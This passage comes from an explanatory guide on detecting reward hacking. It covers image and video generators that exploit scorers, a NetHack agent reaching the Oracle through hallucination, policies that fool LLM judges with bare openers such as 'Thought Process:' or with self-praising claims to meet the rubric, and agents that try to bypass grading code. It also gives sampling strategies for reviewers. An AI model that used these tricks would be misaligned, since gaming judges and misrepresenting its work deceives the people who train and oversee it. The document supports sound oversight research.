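This chose the clean image in 80% of the pairs. The figure would be too optimistic if the 202 pairs shared images with the 200 examples, so a separate benchmark is a better test. On that benchmark, GPT-4o rated the realism of images from generators trained with and without the added reward:

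| Trained on | Small model | With ArtifactReward | Large model | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original generator) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Realism improved in every case, but the aesthetic score fell for generators trained on HPS, from 0.61 to 0.55 in the small model. Hong and colleagues consider this drop an expected trade-off because the colours are less exaggerated.

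The first row, however, shows that training did not always make the images less realistic. In the small model, realism rose under all four of the original rewards, even without the correction. In the large model, it fell under HPS and the detector but rose under the other two. Some of the duplicated limbs may therefore be things that Janus-Pro could never draw properly. To find out, one would have to count such faults before and after training, as Luo and colleagues did with the wrong drawer.

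ArtifactReward might catch some faults that nobody has noticed yet, including kinds of distortion that were not among the 200 examples, because its question is broad and the underlying model was trained on many ordinary pictures. But people chose those examples, and the procedure kept whichever wording best reproduced their labels. If the labellers overlooked a fault, the image would count as clean and the wording would shift towards accepting that fault. ArtifactReward also rates one image at a time, so it cannot detect that a generator has started to draw the same face for every prompt. The exemption for artistic styles might itself become an exploit, if distorted images score better when they look deliberately surreal. For these reasons, somebody still has to look at the images the generator produces under the new reward.

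### Videos that score better by standing still

Generated videos can also have too little motion, which is invisible in any single frame. Many teams score videos with models built for still images, which rate each frame separately and cannot measure movement. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that drifted towards motionless videos when its only reward was HPSv3, a later image preference scorer. Adding a reward for good motion counteracted this. The motion scorer gave higher scores to certain colours, so the team gave it greyscale video. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), a measure of motion dropped by more than 10 percentage points when an image scorer rated randomly chosen frames. The team avoided this by rating only the last frame.

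Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, investigated this by making the exploit themselves. Someone editing a video might ask to change a walking person's clothes but want the person to keep walking. From each edited clip, they made three worse ones of the same length. One repeated every second frame, one every fourth, and one showed only the first frame throughout. They checked which of the four clips scored highest.

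A combination of standard measures ranked one of the three worse clips highest in 97% of cases. The main cause was a term that rewards similarity between neighbouring frames, which is highest when nothing moves. Without this term the figure was 62%. Two learned video scorers ranked a worse clip highest in 76% and 80% of cases. A scorer that ignored motion and picked at random would do so 75% of the time, because three of the four clips were worse. These two scorers are therefore better described as nearly insensitive to motion than as penalising it. However, one of them also has a separate score for motion quality, which ranked a worse clip highest 98% of the time.

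The 25 raters in a study had no such difficulty, preferring the original to the mildest slowdown in 96% of votes. But they could compare the two clips, and someone who watches a slightly jerky clip on its own might not object.

Training sometimes exploited the weakness. Li and colleagues measured motion with optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames. When they fine-tuned one generator on the combined measures, motion fell by 61%, while a CLIP-based score for matching the prompt went up. With another generator, motion rose by 19%.

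To address this, they trained a new scorer that also receives the differences between frames. They trained it to prefer original clips to slowed ones, and also to clips with random jitter, since otherwise it might have rewarded any movement. On the four-clip test it always chose the original. It also recognized kinds of slowdown it hadn't been trained on. When the false motion came from a different video, it agreed with the human majority in 77% of cases, compared with 90% or more for the slowed clips. So a corrective scorer can also catch faults similar to those its designers knew about, but it becomes less reliable as the faults become less similar.

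The jitter was a sensible precaution. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite exploit, in which a generator rewarded too much for motion produces flicker and camera shake.

Some video generators learn from reward scores given to unfinished videos. This saves computation because the training code doesn't have to turn the generator's internal representation into pictures. *CoRe* (Su, Han et al., 2026) shows how quickly this training can fail. In one run, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps while a benchmark measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. The score for keeping the subject consistent improved slightly, as expected if the subject hardly moves. In a run without an extra term to keep the generator close to real videos, the picture began to blur around step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.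 A team that looked at a sample every 100 steps would have seen the collapse but missed the earlier blurring and grid patterns.

Lively videos can be wrong too. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a generator to make videos of an agent solving a maze, with a vision-language model as the judge. The generator learned to show the agent moving confidently along plausible but incorrect paths. A viewer has to trace the path through the maze to catch this.

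It can also help to make a suspected exploit by hand and score it. Li and Gao's team did this for *EgoForge* (2026), a generator of first-person videos of tasks, by making a clip that showed the finished task from beginning to end, with no action. The clip scored 0.82 for matching the goal but only 0.44 overall, below the median of 0.68 for the generator's own videos, so the generator would not have gained from this shortcut.

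### What to check in images

It is best to compare pictures made from the same prompt and random seed at different checkpoints, as Black and colleagues did. The generator starts from the same noise each time, so the differences come from training. The comparison also shows whether a fault was there from the start.

Reviewers need to see several pictures per prompt, because a generator can lose variety while each picture still looks fine. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measures this loss over 64 images per prompt, and a person can scan a grid of that size quite quickly. A grid also makes repeated backgrounds obvious. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) treats white backgrounds as a warning sign. Reviewers also need to view three-dimensional objects from all sides, because a generator that learns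 from flat views may give an object several front faces. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes this problem, which is similar to the robot's camera trick.

Looking will not reveal information hidden in an image in ways the eye cannot see, but it can cover the following:

| What to look at | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Any writing, especially writing nobody asked for | It states what the picture should have shown, or it has grown to fill the scene |
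| Numbers and positions in the prompt | The picture has the right objects but the wrong count or arrangement |
| Colours and backgrounds across a grid | Everything is garish, or the backgrounds have become plain or identical |
| Hands, limbs, outlines and places where objects touch, at full size | Parts are duplicated, twisted or merged |
| Fine texture, enlarged | There is noise, blur or a regular grid |
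| A video at normal speed, next to one from the original generator | It barely moves, or it flickers and shakes |
| The action in a video, followed from start to finish | The movement is smooth, but it does not do what the prompt asked |

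## Reading transcripts and answers scored by language models

The generator that wrote the number into its turtle picture earned reward by stating what the picture should have shown. A policy that produces text can always do this, because the judge receives both the work and any claim to have done it as text. Text also takes longer to inspect than a picture, and a reader often has to know the subject to notice a wrong answer.

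### An Oracle on the first level

The NetHack agent that reached the Oracle without going down the dungeon is a fairly easy case for a reader. The game shows its dungeon as letters and symbols and reports events in short messages, so a recording is halfway between a video and a transcript. The agent, from *Motif* (2023) by Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, had two rewards, and the exploit worked on only one of them.

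The first reward came from a language model. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of messages from recorded games and chose the one that suggested better progress, or neither. A small network learned to score messages in line with these choices. The second reward was the task's own, 50 points when the game environment detected that the agent had found the Oracle. The agent trained on a weighted sum:

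$$R = 0.1\,\frac{s(m)}{N(m)^3} + 10\,r_{\text{task}}$$

Here $s(m)$ is the score of the current message, $N(m)$ counts how often that message has appeared in the current game, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is 50 on success and 0 otherwise. Messages that scored below the median added nothing. A new message two standard deviations above the average added 0.2, and finding the Oracle added 500.

Agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. (Dharna and colleagues gave the figure as 40% in 2026, but the original is safer.) By that measure, this was a breakthrough, because the Oracle lives below the fifth level and no earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues looked at the games to find out what behaviour explained their large gains, and they found the trick with the yellow mold. The trick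 took a lot of skill. The agent first had to survive, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it met a mold. After eating the mold's corpse, it had to find another monster and leave it alone, even if the monster attacked first. Then it had to stay alive until the monster, which might look like a Yeti for a while, took on the Oracle's appearance. A reader could follow all this on the screen, where the word "Hallu" appeared at the bottom while the agent was hallucinating.

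The agents exploited the 50-point reward from the game environment. The language-model reward scored only messages and did not affect whether the task counted as complete. But agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, and the language-model reward probably supplied the skills for it. Its highest-scoring messages include several about killing monsters and two that offer the agent a corpse to eat, and agents trained with it also survived longer. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition" because, in their account, each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own but their sum did not.

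The language-model reward also sent the agent into endless loops when the team removed the division by $N(m)$ in a test on a different task. Llama 2 favoured messages about using armour and weapons, which the agent's controls did not allow.

To test whether the method could solve the Oracle task properly, the team stopped counting successes that occurred during a hallucination. Agents still found the Oracle, though less often. This supports the method, but it does not validate the original 30%, most of which came from agents that had hardly moved.

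Inspecting one training run can give false confidence about the next. When the team reworded the prompt for Llama 2, keeping its meaning very similar, and trained again with the original check, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the task of maximising the game score. The loophole was there both times, but the small change in wording determined whether the agent learned to exploit it. Someone who had inspected only the reworded run would have had no reason to doubt the check.

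### Replies that stop after the opening words

When a question has a known solution, a judge can compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. A policy can cheat even when the judge has the correct answer, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when one of their own training runs collapsed. The policy, an open model with 7 billion parameters called Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions with four attempts at each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was about ten times as large and gave a reward of 1 if it judged that the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

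The first sign of trouble was the length of the responses, which fell to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the same time the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, shot up. When the team read the responses, they found that the policy no longer answered the questions. They then gave it 5,000 new ones, with these results:

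| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| "Thought Process:" | 94.26% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 3.00% |
| Eleven similar openers | 1.98% |

The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct. Anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the policy could answer nine questions in ten.

As with the wrong drawers, the behaviour could spread once it scored above the policy's current average, and a bare opener that passes 90% of the time will beat the average of most policies. A small training penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

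Falling length was a useful warning here, although replies can also get shorter for a harmless reason, such as the policy learning to leave out padding. Reading a few of the shortest replies shows whether the policy is reward hacking, because a reply that consists only of "Thought Process:" contains no solution.

Zhao and colleagues went on to test whether other judges had the same weakness. They wrote ten empty responses, including a single blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, and submitted them as answers to five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them:

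| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models are old by now, and newer judges may well do better. Of the two Qwen models, the larger did much worse, even though its verdicts on 500 ordinary responses had agreed more closely with those of human graders. Its kappa was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the smaller model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A team choosing between the two by agreement with people would have picked the one that accepted empty replies more often.

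Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this, they found that removing the question from the judge's prompt often helped a great deal. On a set of grade-school maths problems, it cut the larger Qwen model's average rate of accepting empty responses from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so their explanation can't be complete. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. It raised the smaller Qwen model's average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

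Filtering out known phrases would not have helped much either. The team searched for sentences similar to the original ones and found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted as correct on 50% of the grade-school problems. A better fix was to train a judge on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. The smaller of the two judges trained this way accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them had been among its examples. But the test used fixed phrases, and training a policy against the new judge might turn up others that it accepts.

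### Answers that vouch for themselves

For health advice or scientific explanations, there is often no reference answer. Many teams write a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria with weights, and have a judge decide which criteria each answer meets. A common formula for the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, negative if it describes a fault, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion applies and 0 if not. An answer can therefore earn reward by meeting a criterion, or by containing something that the judge mistakes for meeting it.

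Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, encountered reward hacking early on, when training covered only a few abilities. Rewards seemed too high, so they examined the rollouts with anomalously high scores offline and sorted the recurring tricks into categories. From these they wrote an additional rubric against reward hacking and used it in all later stages. Their system can treat such a rubric as a veto, so an answer that fails it loses the reward from all other criteria.

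Afterwards the spikes in reward subsided and the team could train for longer. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because it shows only that training became more stable. A trick that earns a small, steady bonus would not cause a spike, and someone who looked only at the highest scores could easily miss it.

Real judges tend to have several biases at once, which is why Wang and colleagues planted known ones in theirs. One bias still shows up clearly in ordinary rubric training, where a judge may give answers credit for self-praise. The best evidence comes from *OPD Before RL*, by a different team (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares two ways of preparing a small model for rubric training on science questions. In one, the model imitated finished answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned to match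 the larger model's predictions for each next token. Both versions then trained on rubric scores from a judge, Qwen3-32B.

After 600 steps of this training, the first version scored 0.830 and the second 0.894. Judging by the scores, both methods appeared to work and the second was slightly better, but the answers were very different. One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a physics formula for the probability of each state of a system, under an unusual constraint. The first version's answer described a derivation and added "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it a perfect 1.000. The second version wrote out the formulas and got 0.648.

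To find out how common this was, the team searched all the answers for references to the rubric and for phrases describing the answer's own correctness, structure or length. The search flagged 75.2% of the first version's answers and 1.7% of the second's. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. The first version's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. Only the flagged answers' scores could change, so the first version's flagged answers must have lost about 0.43 / 0.752 ≈ 0.57 points on average.

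That is strong evidence that a large part of the reward came from self-praise, because only the instructions changed while the judge and the answers stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger if the team had regraded all the answers. A stricter instruction may also lower the scores of honest answers, and the second version is a weak control for this because so few of its answers went through the stricter grading. The 0.404 is also not a settled measure of quality, since models trained by the first method scored 0.682 or 0.815, depending on their size, when GPT-4o-mini graded them and had to quote supporting text.

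The habit may have come from the answers that the first version imitated. A model that can see a rubric while writing can easily add a remark that its answer meets the rubric, and if the judge rewards such remarks, further training makes them more common. Teams that start from imitated answers should therefore read some of those answers too.

### Answers that look normal one at a time

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier report of answers that evaluate themselves at length, but the exploits in their own runs are harder to see. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They noticed the problem when a panel of three leading models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. With the weak judge, the training reward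 rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off.

They measured exploitation every 25 steps, using the criteria for which an answer had just gained credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject. For example, if the judge credits ten equally important criteria at step 100 that it did not credit at step 75, and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% for medicine and 19–28% for science.

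Across all the runs there were 53,447 wrong credits. A language model described why each had happened, and the team grouped the descriptions:

- In 36.0% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer covered only some of them. It might ask for a drug's dose and its main side effect, for example, and the answer gives only the dose.
- In 34.6% the judge credited something that the answer had only implied or had left out.
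- In 29.4% the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

A reader wouldn't recognize reward hacking from one such answer, because it looks like an ordinary incomplete answer that a judge scored too high. The proportions of the three groups also hardly changed during training. The number of wrong credits did change, but a reader can't see that without counting them.

Even a judge that applies the rubric well can reward answers that are worse overall. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel members compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

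The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and that the panel consists of models that may share the judges' blind spots. Still, the panel agreed with expert human graders about as well as such graders usually agree with each other.

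### What to check in text

A reader who knows where to find the Oracle in NetHack can spot the exploit from one successful game, and can see the judge's weakness from one self-praising answer that received full marks. Reading a few more outputs is still useful. Someone who sees "Thought Process:" once may think a technical fault cut the reply short, and will only realise that the policy always does this after reading the next few.

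For a single output, these checks are worth the time:

- Cross out every sentence in which the answer describes or praises itself, and see what remains. The same goes for flattery of the user. Scoring the shortened answer again shows whether those sentences were earning reward.
- For each criterion that the judge credited, find the words that meet it. If it has two parts, find both.
- For a reported success in a game or another long task, look at the recorded state at that moment. In NetHack, the dungeon level would have been enough.
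- If the output is very short, check whether it contains an answer at all.

Partly met criteria and padded answers show up only across many outputs, and often only next to the original model's answers to the same questions. It is best to compare such pairs without the rubric first. The panel's preference reversed when it had no rubric, and a person who goes through an answer ticking off criteria may overlook the same faults as the judge. Other checks for a batch:

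- Sort the answers by their first few words. In the collapsed run, 13 openers made up more than 99% of the replies.
- Follow the average length in both directions. It fell in that run, but rose in the runs with padded answers.
- Once a suspicious phrase turns up, count it at several checkpoints. A phrase that was equally common before training is probably just a habit of the model.
- Check the facts in a few of the longest answers, since an answer can become more complete and less accurate at the same time.

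## Choosing which rollouts to look at

The checks so far apply to rollouts someone has already picked, but a training run produces far more than anyone can look at. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, with language-model judges as the only reward. Each run lasted 300 steps and produced 76,800 answers. Reading 200 of them covers about a quarter of one percent. Whether those 200 include an exploit depends on how common it is and how the reader picked the answers.

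### The chance of seeing an exploit at least once

Take an exploit with prevalence $p$, meaning that a share $p$ of the rollouts show it. A randomly chosen rollout is free of it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ random rollouts are all free of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing the exploit at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, a reviewer needs 299 random rollouts if the prevalence is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the prevalence gives nearly the same answer. Similarly, if a reviewer sees no exploits in $n$ random rollouts, the prevalence is probably below $3/n$. Rocamonde and colleagues watched 100 rollouts for each of their humanoid's poses, so even if they had seen no exploits for a pose, they could only have concluded that the prevalence was probably below about 3%.

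This assumes the reviewer recognises every exploit. If the reviewer recognises only a share $r$ of them, $rp$ replaces $p$ in the formula. With $r$ at 70%, the number of rollouts needed rises from 299 to 427.

The true rate may be much lower. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for protecting tests of AI agents against manipulation, includes an experiment in which a language model received the task, the transcript and the outcome of each attempt, and had to decide whether the agent had hacked its reward. Going by the majority of three verdicts, it missed 65% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts. A person may well do better, but the last column shows what a recognition rate of 35% would mean:

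| Prevalence | Rollouts needed if the reviewer recognises every case | 70% of cases | 35% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 855 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 8,558 |

Even these figures are optimistic if the reviewer has a blind spot, because the formula treats every rollout as an independent chance to notice a hack. For example, watching more clips of the robot claw from the same camera would not have helped the reviewer notice the problem.

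Training makes a successful exploit easier to find because it makes the exploit more common. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 answers from their policy before training for 14 known kinds of trick, such as answering with a lone curly bracket, and found 19 instances. A person reading at random would need about 27,500 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. But tricks this rare did not become common within 300 steps of training, so missing them would have done little harm. To study exploitation at all, the team had to plant the tricks in the policy's fine-tuning examples. Once an exploit appears in 20% of outputs, reading 14 at random gives the same 95% chance of seeing it. It therefore makes sense to read a small random sample from each of many checkpoints rather than spend all the reading time on one.

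### What default recording keeps

A reviewer can watch only the rollouts that the training code has saved. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning, calls rollouts episodes and numbers them from 0. By default, its video recorder saves the episodes below 1,000 whose numbers are perfect cubes (0, 1, 8, 27 and so on), then every thousandth episode from 1,000 on. A run of 100,000 episodes produces 109 videos, ten of them from the first thousand episodes.

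This schedule captures the first clumsy attempts well but can easily miss behavior that appears late. Suppose an exploit occurs in 10% of the last 10,000 episodes. The recorder keeps only ten videos from that stretch, so there is a 35% chance that none of them shows the exploit, even though it occurred in 1,000 episodes. Recording every hundredth episode would give 100 videos and make a complete miss very unlikely. Gymnasium's user guide *Recording Agents* recommends a video every 100 to 1,000 episodes during training, plus extra recordings triggered by interesting episodes.

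Regular spacing can also hide part of every rollout. The documentation of Isaac Lab, a framework for training robots in simulation, has an example that records a 200-step clip every 1,500 steps. If every rollout lasts exactly 500 steps, each clip starts at the beginning of a rollout and stops 300 steps before its end. A reviewer could watch hundreds of these clips without finding out whether the robot ever lets go of an object it is holding. Starting the clips at random times, or recording whole rollouts, avoids the problem.

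### One camera, one seed, one checkpoint

Even a large collection of videos can be a biased sample. The Isaac Lab example sets a single camera position, which is a problem if the scorer uses the same view. Some poses can also be impossible to evaluate from a given view, which is partly why Rocamonde and colleagues replaced the humanoid's original camera. If the training code saves the positions of all objects as well as the video, reviewers can later render a suspicious rollout from another angle.

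Simulations often run in many parallel copies. Recording only one is convenient but can miss differences between them. In the second round of the FetchReach project, videos from a single copy would have shown only one of the scorer's two camera views.

Teams also tend to train several policies with different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run) and show videos of the best one. If "best" means the highest proxy reward, these videos are a good place to look for exploits, since the policy may have earned that reward by cheating. But videos of a single policy are weak evidence that the reward is safe. With one of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested on hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the judge in only one run out of three, so anyone who inspected just one of the other two would have found nothing wrong. Chance was not the only difference between the three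 runs, because they also varied in how strongly the team had planted each trick.

Watching only successes or only failures is also risky. The simulator counted the robot that opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, as a failure, so a reviewer watching only successes would have missed it. The NetHack agent that completed the Oracle task by hallucinating was counted as a success, so it would not have appeared among the failures.

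Many people look only at the last checkpoint, so they may miss exploits that appeared and disappeared earlier in training. Lyu and colleagues planted two tricks in each of several policies. In three out of four runs in one part of this experiment, the second trick took hold 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. The judge accepted the second trick more often, so it could spread even after the first had become common. A team that saw only the final outputs and blocked the second trick would leave the first one available. In two other runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had originally taken over and repeated the training. A different trick took over each time, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other, so a team has to check rollouts again after any fix.

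### Random, highest-scoring, stratified and triggered selection

Reviewers have four main ways of choosing rollouts:

| Selection | Good for | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Estimating prevalence without a prior suspicion | Rare exploits |
| Highest reward | Exploits that pay very well | Failed attempts and exploits that earn a modest bonus |
| Some from every group of tasks or prompts (stratified) | Exploits confined to a small group | Rare exploits spread over all the groups |
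| After a change in some measurement | Sudden shifts in behaviour | Exploits present from the start, and those that leave the measurements unchanged |

A random sample can easily miss exploits when they are rare, as an audit from September 2026 shows. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks that involve files, software tools and business systems. The team audited 4,352 trajectories, which are complete records of the agent's actions. Automatic detectors first looked for signs such as tampering with the grader or a high reward for very little work. A second stage reviewed each trajectory in the context of its task, and every suspicious case got another, independent review. The team confirmed a case only if it could trace the manipulation to a specific action. It confirmed four, all from repeated attempts at the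 same task.

A random sample of 100 of these trajectories would include at least one of the four about 9% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding one, a reviewer would have to read about 2,300, more than half of the total.

Although the four cases share a task, it is better to start by watching one attempt at each of many tasks than every attempt at a few. Suppose, for illustration, that the trajectories came from 272 tasks with 16 attempts each. Watching all 16 attempts at six random tasks takes 96 rollouts and gives only a 2% chance of including the task with the hacks. Watching one attempt at each of 96 random tasks takes the same number of rollouts and gives a 9% chance of seeing a hack. As soon as one attempt looks wrong, it is best to watch every other attempt at that task.

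The Accio Team concludes that reward hacking at this model's scale came mainly from defects in tasks and graders, not from strategic deception by the model. Four cases from one task are thin evidence for so general a claim. Defective tasks are still worth looking for, and the team describes one useful sign of them, which is success on a task that should be impossible. Some of its synthetic tasks could not be done as instructed, for example because a required tool did not work, but an agent could still pass by reading the service's database directly. Such successes are easy to list, and all of them are worth looking at.

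#### Taking some from every group

Stratified selection helps most when an exploit is concentrated in a small group. For example, an image generator might receive 20 types of prompt. One type, which asks for a certain number of animals, makes up 2% of all prompts, and the generator cheats on half of those. It therefore cheats on 1% of prompts overall, so 100 random pictures have a 63% chance of including at least one case. Taking five pictures from each type also gives 100 pictures, but raises the chance to 97%. A reviewer gets this benefit only after separating the counting prompts into their own group.

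Difficulty is a good way to form groups when the reward comes from a judge. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that used the same judge and the same random seed but had either hard or easy problems. The policy learned an exploit in seven of the hard runs and in none of the easy ones. Their training method, which is a common one, has the policy answer each question eight times and compares the rewards within the group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers, each accepted answer receives the weight

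$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On a hard problem, a trick may be the only one of the eight answers that the judge accepts, which gives it a weight of 2.47. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, which is more likely on an easy problem, each accepted answer gets only 0.35. The same trick therefore changes the policy far more when honest answers usually fail. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, which may have contributed to the result. No run mixed them, so the experiment does not rule out that an exploit learned on hard problems later spreads to easy ones. Hard problems are still the best place to look early on.

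The same work offers a way to decide which known tricks to look for first. Before training, the team measured how often the policy produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. One that appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the trick with the highest product took hold first. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A list of a judge's worst weaknesses is therefore an unreliable guide without knowing how often the policy produces each trick. The method can't rank tricks that nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep some random rollouts in every sample.

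#### Starting with the highest scores

Reviewing the highest-scoring outputs first can be a very efficient way to find reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports how many outputs with rewards above 0.85 were exploitative: 74 of 106 for flattery, 109 of 119 for padding answers, and 303 of 305 for gaming coding tasks. A reviewer who opened a handful of these outputs would almost certainly see an exploit, but would overestimate how common exploits were, since they appeared in only 26%, 40% and 42% of all outputs, respectively.

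Reading only the highest-scoring rollouts misses exploit attempts that earn no reward. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of AI agents on very long software tasks, found a clear attempt to bypass the checking program in 132 of 1,300 rollouts, or about one in ten. The defences caught every attempt, and none earned a reward. The highest-scoring rollouts would therefore have included none of them, while a random sample of 28 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. An attempt that earns nothing is not yet reward hacking, strictly speaking, but a team about to train on such tasks would still want to know about it, because training would start to reward these attempts if the defences had a single gap.

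#### Looking when something changes

A change in behaviour can be a reason to inspect rollouts even when the reward stays flat. The Accio Team tracks the number of turns, trajectory length and tool-call patterns alongside the reward. In one run, the reward had stopped rising while the share of tool calls made in parallel swung widely from step to step. The reward began to improve once that share settled. The change may have been a harmless reorganisation, and the team sensibly treats such drift as a reason to inspect the run rather than stop it.

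In the run that ended in "Thought Process:", the collapse in answer length would have set off almost any trigger. Slow changes are harder to detect. An alarm that compares each checkpoint with the previous one may never go off if an exploit gains only half a percentage point at a time. Comparing each checkpoint with the start of training avoids this, unless the policy was already using the exploit then.

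### Finding when an exploit began

Once a reviewer has found an exploit, the team needs to know when it began, because earlier checkpoints may still be usable. With a real judge, nobody knows the true starting point. Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, therefore built CHERRL (June 2026), a training environment in which they planted the bias themselves.

CHERRL uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric as usual. The other checks for a single planted feature and returns $b = 1$ if the answer has it and $b = 0$ if not. The policy trains on the sum

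$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

The planted features were certain words or phrases, a friendly tone, self-praise and a three-part format. Wang and colleagues tried each on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit six of the eight combinations. It did not learn to use the friendly tone on the instruction tasks or the three-part format on the health questions, possibly because those features were too rare in those tasks.

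They define the onset as the first step at which two measurements, averaged over five neighbouring steps, both pass a threshold:

1. The average gap between the reward and the clean score reaches 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
2. The feature appears in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the outputs with nearly perfect rewards.

There is no obviously correct threshold, so they tried all 12 combinations and took the step that came up most often. The earliest and latest results give a range:

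| Task and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, certain phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The last column compares successful and unsuccessful answers from the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers. Such features tended to spread early, probably because training rewarded them along with the answers they appeared in. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers and took more than 450 steps to spread. Six runs show only a rough pattern, but it suggests that early inspection should include pleasant features already common in successful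 answers. In the two self-praise runs, finding no problem at step 400 would have been weak evidence that none would appear later.

The first threshold shows how common an exploit already is at its onset. Each output with the feature adds 0.5 to the gap, so an average gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all outputs earn the bonus. A reader then needs 18 random outputs for a 95% chance of including one, by the formula at the start of this section. Recognising the exploit is harder than sampling it. In one of the health runs, the exploit was a closing line that told users to feel free to ask more questions. A reader will probably think this line polite, but become suspicious after going back to step 50 and finding that most answers there lack it.

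Wang and colleagues recommend the following procedure to people who audit a run:

1. Find a candidate, by comparing outputs from early and late in training.
2. Measure its prevalence at widely spaced checkpoints.
3. Find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which it rises.
4. Look closely at the steps between those two.

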